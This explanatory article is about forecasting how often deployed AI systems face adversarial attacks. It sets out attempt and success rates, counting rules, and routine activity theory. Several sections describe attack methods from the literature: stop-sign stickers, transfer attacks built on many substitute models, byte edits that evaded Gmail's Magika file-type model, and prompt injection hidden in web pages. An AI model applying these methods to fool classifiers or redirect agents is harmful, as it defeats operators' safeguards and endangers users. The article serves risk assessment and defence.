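# Predicting how often deployed AI systems will face adversarial attacks

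## What is being predicted and how attacks are counted

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system behave in ways its operator does not want, by manipulating its inputs, its training data or access to it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that more than 11,000 papers on such attacks were published between 2021 and July 2024. Most of this research is about whether an attack can succeed, whereas a forecaster wants to know how many times people will attempt one against a deployed system over a stated amount of use.

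In the standard example, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that an image classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The classifier made that mistake in 100% of the still images they took in the laboratory. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car, driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. The classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled.

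The conditions made the attack easier, because the researchers had built the classifier themselves, knew its internals, and cropped each picture by hand before classifying it. When they cropped the pictures partly at random, the success rate fell to about 70%. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), disputed that the signs worked on standard detectors, which have to find a sign in the scene before naming it. Even if the stickers fooled every car on the road, nobody could work out from the experiment how many people will put them on signs, which is the number an operator needs.

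### Kinds of attack and what the attacker knows

The sticker is a case of evasion, which means changing an input so that a model misjudges it. Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For instance, an attacker might send spam full of ordinary words until a filter trained on it starts to block ordinary mail. Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by querying it and training on the answers, as a rival might do with a translation service. Indirect prompt injection, the newest of the four, means placing instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as a web page or a job advertisement, to try to redirect it. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the outside text in one stream, with no reliable boundary between them.

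Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attackers can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the model's output, and many of the most striking laboratory results depend on gradients. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case, which is a good reason to study them but does not show that such attackers are common.

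### From vulnerability to harm

Discussions of AI security often confuse vulnerabilities, attempts, successes and harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. An attempt occurs when somebody tries to exploit one in a real system. The attempt succeeds if it achieves the attacker's aim, and harm is the loss or damage that success causes the operator or anyone else.

In ordinary software, the first two can be far apart. CIO Dive, citing the security firm VulnCheck, reported that attackers exploited less than 1% of software vulnerabilities over the past year. In 2025 the firm tracked more than 14,400 exploits (code written to take advantage of a flaw) for about 10,500 distinct vulnerabilities. AI-generated demonstration code accounted for a large part of that year's increase in exploits, and much of it did not work.

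Vulnerabilities found with the help of AI have so far had roughly the same confirmed exploitation rate as vulnerabilities overall. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and could confirm that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through its Project Glasswing. Of these, 126 had entered the public list of vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck could confirm exploitation of one. Many of these flaws are recent and attackers may yet exploit more of them, but a forecast that treated each new flaw as a coming attack would so far have been wrong about almost all of them.

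The four ideas fit into a simple chain:

expected harm per year = exposure × attempt rate × success rate × cost per success

Exposure is the amount of use over which attacks are counted, measured in units such as predictions made, pages read, or device-years (one device in use for one year). The attempt rate is the number of attempts per unit of exposure, whether or not they work. The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

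Suppose a delivery company has 2,000 camera-guided vehicles, which gives it 2,000 vehicle-years of exposure each year. A laboratory has found an attack that works 95% of the time, and each success costs $20,000 on average. The expected harm then depends almost entirely on how often attackers attempt it, which the laboratory did not measure.

| Attempts per vehicle-year | Success rate | Expected harm per year |
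|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | $3,800,000 |
| 0.001 | 95% | $38,000 |
| 0.00001 | 95% | $380 |
| 0.001 | 50% | $20,000 |

Cutting the success rate from 95% to 50% roughly halves the harm, while varying the attempt rate across a plausible range changes the harm by a factor of ten thousand. This is partly because a success rate of 95% can barely increase, whereas an attempt rate has no upper limit.

The factors in the chain depend on each other. An attack that works and is profitable will attract imitators, some of them clumsy enough to lower the success rate. Averaging the cost can also obscure a small chance of a terrible outcome. And every passing car may encounter the same sticker, so the cost of "one success" depends on whether the forecaster counts the sticker or the misread frames.

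*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses a shorter chain, multiplying the probability of an attack by its cost. It defines that probability as the fraction of all predictions that are attacks, and assumes pessimistically that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. This works for comparing an ordinary model with a hardened one. For forecasting, it is better to keep attempts and successes separate, because the evidence for each comes from a different source. Testers can measure a success rate in a week, but an attempt rate has to come from records of what people actually do.

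### Choosing the event

A forecast needs a rule for what counts as an attack, clear enough that two people reading the same incident report would reach the same verdict. Software security already has a workable rule, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited "in the wild", meaning against real systems. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts count, even against a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to observe attackers. Scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code do not count. How easy a flaw would be to exploit does not affect whether it is listed.

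Most of this also applies to AI, but "malicious code" has no clear counterpart when the attack is a sticker or a sentence.

Raff and colleagues define an attack on machine learning as "real-world" if it happened outside academia, the target organisation did not want it, and the perpetrator meant harm. They reviewed well-known cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and found that many did not meet this definition. They give six reasons for discounting a case. Three concern what took place: the attack happened in a purely academic setting, academics ran it against a realistic or live system without malice, or a third party disclosed the flaw and the victim dealt with it. The other three concern whether the attack makes sense: the attacker had an easier route, would not have reached their goal, or faced a defender with good protection outside machine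 learning.

A counting rule should include only the reasons that concern what happened. The other reasons are good grounds for expecting a low rate, but a forecaster who builds them into the definition of an attack has assumed that the rate is low. For example, an attack still counts if a criminal uses an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked.

Researchers disagree more about whether to count attacks that people carry out by hand. Raff and colleagues leave out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. Vassilev and colleagues include such cases. Their list of real-world evasion attacks includes more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity verification service ID.me in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up photographs and videos of somebody else to claim unemployment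 benefits. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues also use a broad definition, which covers any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whatever the technique.

The broad reading of "adversarial attack" suits forecasting better, because a benefits agency loses the same money whether it is fooled by a rubber mask or an optimised pattern of pixels. Four awkward cases show what this reading implies.

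A teenager shoots a stop sign, and a self-driving car later misreads it. This is not an adversarial attack, because the teenager had no AI system in mind, though the car's maker still has to deal with the damaged sign. Intent can be hard to determine afterwards. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to resemble graffiti because graffiti on signs is common and people ignore it. An inspector may therefore have to record the intent behind a defaced sign as "unknown".

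An attack is "in the wild" if someone other than a researcher or tester carries it out against a system in real use. A researcher who fools a commercial malware detector and reports the flaw to the vendor has not carried out such an attack, even though the manipulation is deliberate and the product is real. Vassilev and colleagues draw the same line when they describe researchers' evasion of Cylance and Proofpoint products as demonstrations that did not result in attacks in the wild. The researcher's report is useful evidence about the success rate but does not add to the count of attempts. It may raise the count later because, as CISA points out, public demonstration code can make real exploitation more likely.

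A website owner might hide text in a page telling AI crawlers to ignore its content. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched a very large crawl of the web and found that site operators had placed 80.6% of the injected instructions, and that protecting content was a common aim. Raff and colleagues' rule would exclude a purely protective notice because it lacks malice. But the notice fits the definition of an adversarial attack, because the owner deliberately changes what an AI system reads to make it do something the system's operator does not want. It should count, with a label that lets anyone forecasting theft or fraud exclude it.

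Finally, the count includes cases where a user gets an unauthorised discount from a shop's chatbot just by persisting in conversation. Leaving these cases out would remove one of the easiest attack methods from the forecast.

People will go on disagreeing about whether cases like these count as attacks. If an incident log has only a yes-or-no column, they have to settle that disagreement before they can record a case. Recording intent, method and outcome separately is better, because anyone can then count the attacks in the same log under a different definition.

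| Case | Intent | Method | Outcome to record | Attempt in the wild? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager shoots a stop sign | Vandalism, no AI in mind | Damage to the object | Sign misread or read correctly | No |
| Researcher reports a flaw | Testing | Crafted input to a real product | Detector fooled or not, vendor's response | No |
| Website owner turns crawlers away | Self-protection | Hidden instructions on own page | Crawler complies or carries on | Yes |
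| User fools a chatbot by hand | Gain or amusement | Typed persuasion | Discount granted or refused | Yes |

### Choosing the unit and the period

The 80,000 attempts at ID.me are a count, and calculating a rate requires dividing them by the number of identity checks the service ran in those six months.

The same number of attacks can seem high or low depending on what it is divided by. Suppose a vendor's fraud-detection model runs on 5,000 payment terminals in 40 organisations and makes 200 million predictions a year. The vendor has logged 600 attempts to fool it, spread over 12 of the organisations.

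| Unit | Rate |
|---|---|
| Per prediction | 3 in a million |
| Per device-year | 0.12 |
| Per organisation-year | 15 |
| Organisations with at least one attempt in the year | 30% |

All four lines are correct, so someone with a case to make can choose the figure that makes attacks look common (15) or rare (three in a million). The units convert into one another. Each terminal makes 40,000 predictions a year, so three attacks per million predictions is 0.12 attacks per terminal per year. The harm chain can therefore use any unit, as long as exposure and attempt rate use the same one.

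The choice of unit matters when a forecaster applies a rate to new conditions. If the vendor's customers double their transactions while the same fraudsters keep making the same 600 attempts, the rate per prediction halves, although nobody is safer. The best unit is therefore the one that attacks grow with. A rate per prediction suits a spam or fraud filter, where each message or payment is a separate chance to cheat. A rate per page suits an AI agent that reads the web. Device-years suit cars and cameras, because a vandal has to come to a physical object, which is there all year whether or not anyone is using it. Organisation-years suit poisoning and model extraction, which usually take a campaign against one company.

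It also helps if one decision by one attacker produces about one event. Khodayari and colleagues crawled 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and found 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. One could fairly report this as about twelve thousand attacks or as fewer than three hundred attacked sites. They recommend choosing the unit based on who wrote the text. A site operator can affect thousands of pages by adding one line to a server's settings, so for operators the host is the better unit. On a jobs board, many separate advertisers may each plant their own text on a single host, so the page count is more informative.

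The two rates are close here, at about 8 pages per million and 11 hosts per million, because counting hosts instead of pages reduces both the count and the denominator. Neither is the rate at which an AI agent would encounter such text, since agents do not pick pages at random.

The period matters as much as the unit. Published figures for the share of software vulnerabilities that attackers exploit differ about sixfold:

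- less than 1% over one year, in the VulnCheck figures that CIO Dive reported
- less than 4%, in CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to US federal agencies that drew on data going back to 2019
- about 6% ever, in Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*

The three draw on different records, so the length of the window probably doesn't explain all of the difference. But a longer window does give attackers more time, and Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities more than ten years old.

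The sources also differ on how quickly attacks follow disclosure. According to CISA, attackers use half of the vulnerabilities they ever exploit within two days of disclosure. Cyentia puts the halfway point at 139 days after publication. Such a wide gap suggests the two are measuring different things, and a forecaster using either figure should check which event it is measured from. For AI systems, "attacks in the first year" could similarly mean the first year after a model's release or the first year after someone published the attack, and the two may give quite different numbers. A usable forecast states the start date, the end date, and whether it predicts the number of attempts or the chance of at least one.

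### How the question arose

According to *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018), the first publications on attacking machine learning, from 2004 onwards, fooled spam filters by changing the words of an email. Researchers didn't need to ask whether attackers existed, because spammers were already a familiar problem. The focus changed around 2014, when researchers found that tiny alterations to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. Many papers followed, most of them about images, and many claimed consequences for security without naming anyone who would carry out the attack.

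In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues criticised research on defences. Nearly all of the more than fifty papers they examined assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker would have to fool with an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. They noted that knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it undetectably, and that people already do so. Serban and colleagues made a related complaint that year, arguing that a small change is no different from a large one to a machine, so the size of the change has no bearing on how serious an attack is. In 2020 *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* still described it as unclear how the usual assumptions about attackers applied to real deployments.

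Industry was not much interested in adversarial attacks, according to surveys collected in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to questions about such attacks. When researchers asked practitioners about countermeasures in a 2022 survey, the general reaction was "Why do so?" In 2020, the analyst firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. This was a bad forecast because, although it gave a date and a percentage, nobody could score it properly without an agreed count of cyberattacks, which does not exist.

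*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, presented in February 2023 by researchers from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, argues that real attackers mostly guess. It also points out that a model is one part of a larger system, which outsiders often cannot see or query. Of the 88 papers on machine-learning security that leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, 80% used benchmarks for their experiments. According to the slides for the talk, the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of real attackers computing gradients.

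The paper fairly presented the opposing view that a system should not depend on its attackers' ignorance and that nobody can rule out more capable attackers later. Later papers have argued both sides. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 industrial practitioners, found that the kinds of attack researchers study do apply to AI as companies use it, but that researchers often assume attackers have information that real ones seldom have. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggested that an attacker could do without gradients by making random changes, keeping whichever worked best and continuing from there. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applied the practitioners' argument to systems that detect network intrusions, arguing that outsiders cannot see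 such a model's gradients and that nobody designs these systems for outsiders to query.

Some of this disagreement comes from counting different events. There are almost no recorded cases of an attacker computing gradients against a deployed model, but one company saw 80,000 cases in six months of people deliberately presenting a false input to one. Both sides could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether the people who now hold photographs up to a camera will switch to better methods once those become cheap, which a count of past attempts cannot settle by itself.

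## Testing whether a laboratory attack works on the deployed system

Laboratories usually report how often an attack fools a model on its own, but the success rate in the harm chain is how often the attack works against the whole product. In a product, the attacker may not know which model is running, and software resizes or trims the input before the model receives it. Readings from other sensors may conflict with those from the fooled one. The system may also combine readings over time, fixed rules may override the model, and a person may check the result.

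A rough estimate is the product of the shares of attacks that get past each of these steps. Six steps that each let 80% through would leave 26%. For the delivery company with 2,000 vehicles, at 0.001 attempts per vehicle-year, that would cut the expected harm from $38,000 to about $10,000 a year. Testers should measure each share on the attacks that survived the earlier steps, since those are probably stronger than average. Multiplying the shares can only lower the rate, but some parts of a real product make the attack easier.

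### When the attacker does not have the model

In a transfer attack, an outsider trains a substitute model, designs an attack against it, and tries that attack on the real system. Raff and colleagues write that attackers with partial knowledge succeed 33% of the time or less, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

They cite *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which Raff co-wrote. Its text contains neither number. The closest figure it gives is 35% in one setting, slightly above the supposed ceiling, so the 33% may come from the study's charts.

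The study used image classifiers, and the attacker and victim had the same type of model. The attacker could not query the victim and did not know exactly which images or categories it had been trained on. Richards and colleagues measured success as the fall in the victim's accuracy. If a victim was right 70% of the time before the attack and 35% after it, they would record a success of 35%, even though the attack had halved the number of correct answers. Even a perfect attack could not reach 100% unless the victim had made no mistakes before it. "A third" is therefore a poor discount to apply to other systems.

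The study's other results are more useful to a forecaster. On two of the four main image collections, attacks worked better when the attacker shared more training data with the victim (correlations of 0.81 and 0.82). The correlation was weak on the third and negative on the fourth. On the larger collections, success varied more from run to run when the two models shared fewer categories, which matters to an attacker who gets only one chance. Richards and colleagues also built a version of the attack that randomly ignores some categories during its design, and its results varied much less. They suggest running this version with no shared data and few shared categories to get a lower bound on the attacker's success.

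A determined attacker who lacks full knowledge of a deployed model can make up for much of that by training substitutes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tested Magika, a small model that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's file type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file may go to a scanner that was not built for PDFs. With full access to the model, the researchers could fool it about 90% of the time by changing 10 bytes. When they designed the attack on one substitute and tried it on a separately trained copy, the success rate fell to 35%. They then trained more substitutes and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once, which raised the success rate back towards 90%.

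A transfer attack may fail in a test because the tester used too few substitutes, or the wrong kind. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that the usual tests make this mistake by using only undefended substitutes. Letting the attacker choose a substitute hardened against attacks multiplied the expected damage by 3.73 on one standard image dataset and by 2.15 on another.

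Transfer rates also depend on the attack method. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, the three strongest attacks had median transfer rates of 82% to 88%. Two others averaged 53% and 47%, and the rest had lower rates.

Sometimes an attacker can get the deployed model itself and doesn't need a substitute. Google had published Magika, and at the time of the tests Gmail ran it with the same parameters. Anyone who downloaded it therefore had white-box access to the model Gmail used, although Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical against the average company.

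### How much access outsiders have

To find out how often outsiders have that kind of access, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners in 2023 about what outsiders could do to the AI systems the practitioners worked on. It compared their answers with what six well-studied attacks require. The attacks were poisoning, backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), evasion, model extraction, and two that reveal facts about the training data.

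Each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems. White-box evasion was possible against only 4.1% of them, or about 11 systems, and black-box evasion against 34.6%.

The survey also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published black-box evasion attacks need.

| Queries open to an outsider | Share of systems | Published attacks needing this many |
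|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |
| No answer | 19% | – |

Few systems set their query limit near the number of queries that most of the attacks need, but an attack also works on any system with a higher limit. An attack that needs 500 queries, for example, works on a system that allows a million, and about a quarter of the systems would be open to it.

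The gap was clearer for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Only about a tenth of the practitioners took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, where a stranger could tamper with it. Most of the others took less than 10% or far more than 30%.

These reports come from the people who build the systems, mostly in Europe and North America, and leave out any access those people did not know about. They are still a reasonable starting point for choosing which laboratory result to use when a forecaster knows nothing else about a system.

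### What happens to the input on the way

Even a white-box attacker has to get the input to the model intact. A camera records a sign from changing distances and in changing light, and software then finds the sign, crops it and resizes it. In their stop-sign experiment, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images by hand. In *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues used an automatic detector instead and still fooled their classifier more than 90% of the time in drive-by tests. Their attack therefore didn't depend on manual cropping, but they tested it with a single camera and with a detector and classifier they had put together themselves.

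Testers can check this step by sending the real object or file through the product's normal input channel and recording what reaches the model. If the attack fails, they can use the record to identify which transformation destroyed it. The attacker may be able to design around that transformation, so the failure is reassuring only if the transformation is hard to guess or copy.

Magika reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. When the researchers secretly shifted these positions in the target model, attacks designed on a single substitute model transferred much less often, but those designed on a large set of substitutes, each with its own random shifts, succeeded more than 90% of the time. Sending probe files to the target to narrow down the positions reduced the work further.

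The file also has to keep working after the changes. Changing 5 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time without this requirement, and 13 bytes were needed with it. The requirement makes the attack harder, but files have plenty of room for eight more altered bytes.

Changing conditions may give less protection to newer systems that read text. *CHAI* (2025) placed written commands in scenes viewed by robots and vehicles that run on vision-language models, which process both images and text. On images not used to design the attack, it still worked at least 50% of the time on average, and more than 70% of the time on the GPT model tested, which the paper attributes to that model's better reading of text. Reducing laboratory success rates by the amount measured on an old sign classifier may therefore greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed against a system that can read.

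### Other sensors

In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) reviewed 14 published evasion attacks on self-driving cars and listed four things such attacks may require: the model's parameters, its outputs, control over its input images, or a physical object on a road that the target will use. They argue that real attackers will usually lack the first three. Sitawarin and colleagues had argued that an attacker could rent the same kind of car and query its classifier to build a copy, which would make the first two requirements easier to get around.

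A second sensor helps only if it measures what the attacker has changed. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can confirm that a board is beside the road but is little help in reading what is printed on it. Testers should attack one sensor at a time and log each sensor's reading alongside the combined result, then repeat the test in rain or darkness, when the second sensor may be weaker. If the combined result stays correct, that is evidence that the system withstands that attack in those conditions.

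Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that combining sensors can also amplify an error, and that a vision model's output often goes straight into planning and control. Some cars have no second kind of sensor to check the cameras against. Tesla, for example, has dropped radar and lidar in favour of cameras.

### Memory of signs already seen

The best evidence on finished cars comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Wang and colleagues tried attacks from earlier papers on the sign recognition of four commercial car models, testing 30 combinations three times each. Two of the 30 (6.67%) worked, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

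The attack's success rate differed widely between products, so the 6.67% average does not give the chance that a passing car will misread a sign. On one car, the stop-sign function failed every time. An operator with a fleet of those cars should use a success rate near 100% for that attack, while an operator with one of the resistant models should use a rate near zero.

Wang and colleagues identify memory as one likely reason for the low overall rate. A sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches it, so many commercial systems store a recognised sign until the car has passed it. One correct reading is enough to store a sign, so attackers who want to hide it have to fool the system for the whole approach, while those who want to create a false sign may need only one mistaken reading.

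If a car takes n independent readings of a sign, and the attack fools each one with probability p, the chances are:

hiding a real sign = pⁿ

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car takes 20 independent readings, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of them would hide it from the car only 12% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign in 10% of the readings would get that sign into the car's memory 88% of the time. Real readings are not independent, since one video frame looks much like the next, and some systems may wait for several matching readings before storing a sign. Both factors reduce the difference, but the false-sign attack would still succeed more often.

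This changes how to interpret older results. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers caused a stop sign to be misread as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of sampled video frames. If a car stores the signs it reads, a few correct readings among the remaining frames could be enough for it to store the stop sign, but the misreadings could also make it store a false speed limit. The outcome would then depend on what the car does when it has stored both.

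Testers need to judge a car's complete approach to a sign, from first sight to passing it. They also need to record attacks that hide a real sign separately from attacks that present a false one, because the failure of a hiding attack is weak evidence of whether the same car would accept a false sign.

### Rules and people around the model

In the Gmail tests, the researchers had to get past fixed rules before they could fool Magika. Gmail's interface refused some file types outright, and a file with the .pdf extension appeared to go straight to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it. The researchers started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect. With Gmail's permission, they sent the altered file to a second account of their own, and it arrived.

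This showed that the whole attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed. The 90% in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* is the share of files that Magika misidentified, and the share of malware that Gmail would have delivered is unknown. The recipient also had to open a file without a familiar extension. Opening it worked on one operating system but might not work on others.

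Even so, Gmail's design helped the attacker. Fooling a specialised malware scanner is hard, so the researchers instead fooled the small model that chose the scanner. A tester who had examined only the scanner would have missed this weakness, which was enough to undermine a much larger system. In the car study, by contrast, laboratory results overstated the danger to most of the cars tested.

Testers should run the attack with every rule switched on and note which one stops it. They should give little weight to a rule that the attacker could avoid by renaming a file, and perhaps more to one that requires a verified identity or a payment card. Raff and colleagues recommend both kinds of restriction, along with regular retraining, which shortens the time an attack keeps working.

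Human review is harder to test, because people who expect an attack look more carefully. A fair test mixes a few attacked cases into ordinary work without telling the reviewers, and measures how many they catch and how quickly. It should also check whether attacked cases reach a reviewer. If a company audits a random 1% of predictions, it has only about a 40% chance of reviewing at least one of 50 attacked predictions.

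In cars, the driver acts as the reviewer. Marchiori and colleagues expect drivers to take over when an attack becomes noticeable, but did not measure how often drivers would succeed. The most automated cars may have no pedals or steering wheel for taking over.

### A checklist for converting a published rate

1. Find out what the percentage counts: video frames, files, complete encounters or lost accuracy. Check which inputs it leaves out. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), for example, counts only images that the detector classified correctly before the attack, so its rates leave out mistakes the detector was already making.
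2. Write down what the attacker knew. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) uses four cases: attacker and defender share both training data and model type, only the data, only the model type, or neither. Start from the published result that best matches a real outsider, and check whether the deployed model is public.
3. Check the version. After the tests, Google added a secret scrambling step to Gmail's model, and a well-resourced attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The original 90% no longer describes the product.
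4. With the vendor's permission, try several attack methods and several substitutes, including hardened ones. Keep the best result as well as the average, since a capable attacker would keep the best.
5. Send the attack through the normal entrance under realistic conditions, with all sensors, rules and reviewers in place. Log the result after each step.
6. Count a success only when the product does what the attacker wanted. Record hiding and false-sign attacks separately.
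7. Give a rate for each product and function before averaging them.
8. State the uncertainty. If 30 independent trials all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%.
9. Keep retries out of the success rate. If an attacker tries ten times, the harm chain already counts ten attempts.

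## Assessing offenders, targets and guardians

A success rate measures how often attacks work once someone tries them. Whether anyone will try depends on motive and opportunity, which criminologists have long studied in burglary and car theft. According to routine activity theory, one of their standard tools, a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian in the same place at the same time. A guardian is a person, rule or device that makes an offence harder or riskier.

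### Where the theory came from

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed the theory in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979) to explain why crime in the United States had risen even as incomes and schooling improved. Between 1960 and 1975, the reported robbery rate rose by 263% and the burglary rate by 200%. Earlier theories largely implied that crime would fall as living conditions got better (Farrell et al., 2010).

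Cohen and Felson looked instead at how people spent their days. After the Second World War more married women took jobs and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty in the daytime and more people spent time among strangers. Goods also became easier to carry off. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970.

To test the idea, they took each year from 1947 to 1974, added the number of married women in the labour force to the number of households without a married couple, and divided the sum by the total number of households. Years with a higher ratio had higher rates of homicide, rape, assault, robbery and burglary, even after they allowed for unemployment and the share of young people in the population. This is fairly weak evidence, because many things rose in America over those decades and one national series cannot separate them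 well. But the mechanism is easy to follow and does not require an increase in the number of criminals.

Suppose a town has 100 burglars, and each passes 20 homes a day. If 20% of homes are empty and 10% contain something worth carrying away, each burglar passes 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4 good opportunities a day. If those shares rise to 30% and 20%, the figure rises to 1.2, so burglary could triple with the same 100 burglars.

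A company that lets a model approve refunds makes a similar change. Some customers already cheat on refunds, and they now face software instead of a clerk. Each new system of this kind adds exposure. If the clerk also used to notice suspicious customers, cheating has become safer, so the attempt rate may rise too. A low count of attacks from years when companies used few such systems is therefore a poor guide to how many to expect once they deploy many.

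### Who has a motive

Cohen and Felson assumed a supply of motivated offenders. That is reasonable for burglary, but there may be no one willing to carry out a new attack on an AI system, so a forecaster has to check whether such people exist.

*Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams et al., 2022) reviews research on why people commit computer crimes. The motives include money, revenge, recognition, curiosity, the challenge of beating a security system, and a belief that punishment is unlikely. The evidence is thin, because many of the studies asked students or young people about minor offences, and few reached technically skilled attackers. In one survey, researchers contacted 59,009 account holders at services that knock websites offline for a fee, and 821 gave at least partial answers. When respondents rated their own skill from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 10 and the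 second most common was 1.

A forecaster cannot learn from surveys like this how many people want to fool a given model, so it is more useful to ask who already gains by beating the check that the model performs. The people who tried to fool ID.me, for example, were committing benefit fraud, which is much older than face recognition. If nobody cheated the human or simple rule that the model replaced, a forecaster should have a positive reason for expecting people to cheat the model.

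### What makes a target suitable

The theory judges a target by its value, inertia, visibility and access.

**Value** is what the offender gets from the crime, which may be money, attention or satisfaction. For an AI system, it is what the attacker gains from a wrong output, such as an approved payment or a leaked password. A model that cost $50 million to train may have almost no value in this sense if nobody benefits from its mistakes.

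**Inertia** is whatever makes the target hard to take. For physical goods it is mostly weight, so televisions became easier to steal as they got lighter. *Comparing victims of phishing and malware attacks* (Leukfeldt, 2015) leaves inertia out because it seldom applies to stolen information. For attacks on AI, a reasonable equivalent is the work it takes to make the model fail, such as the number of queries, the number of altered bytes, or the need to fool a car during its whole approach to a sign. Tests that measure a success rate also measure this work.

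**Visibility** is whether offenders notice the target. For an AI system, they must know both that the service exists and that a model makes its decisions. Someone who thinks a human reads job applications will not hide instructions for a language model in theirs.

**Access** is whether offenders can reach the target and get away again. For an AI system, it means being able to give the model an input. Anyone with a sticker can do this to a camera on a public road, but only people who can enter a factory or tamper with its supplies can do it to a model that inspects parts inside.

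These elements affect each other. An attacker who can query a model freely can use the answers to work out how to fool it, so easy access lowers inertia. A forecaster who rates the elements separately should count each protection only once. A query limit, for instance, could go under access or inertia, but not both.

### Guardians, handlers and managers

Later criminologists divided the job of preventing crime among three roles. A guardian protects the target. Felson added handlers to the theory in 1986. These are people whose opinion the offender cares about, such as a parent or an employer, and who can talk the offender out of the crime. In 1994, John Eck added place managers, such as landlords or bartenders, who run the place where a crime might happen.

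The table lists the offenders, targets and guardians for three AI systems. The robotaxi is a driverless car carrying paying passengers in a large city. The fraud model scores card payments at online shops and blocks the suspicious ones. The web-browsing agent reads pages for a user and can send email without the user's approval, but needs approval before it spends money.

| System | Guardians | Handlers | Place managers |
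|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Passengers, passers-by, remote staff, the car's cameras | Friends and parents of vandals, organisers of a protest | City street departments, owners of car parks |
| Fraud model | Fraud analysts, cardholders who check their statements | Families and probation officers, employers of dishonest shop staff | Online shops, the payment company that can close an account |
| Web-browsing agent | The user, filters on incoming text, the request for approval | Clients and employers of whoever writes the page | Website hosts, moderators of a jobs board |

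Handlers are probably the weakest of the three groups here. A fraudster in another country may have no handler the payment company could contact, though a marketing firm that hides instructions in its clients' web pages has several handlers, since any client might object.

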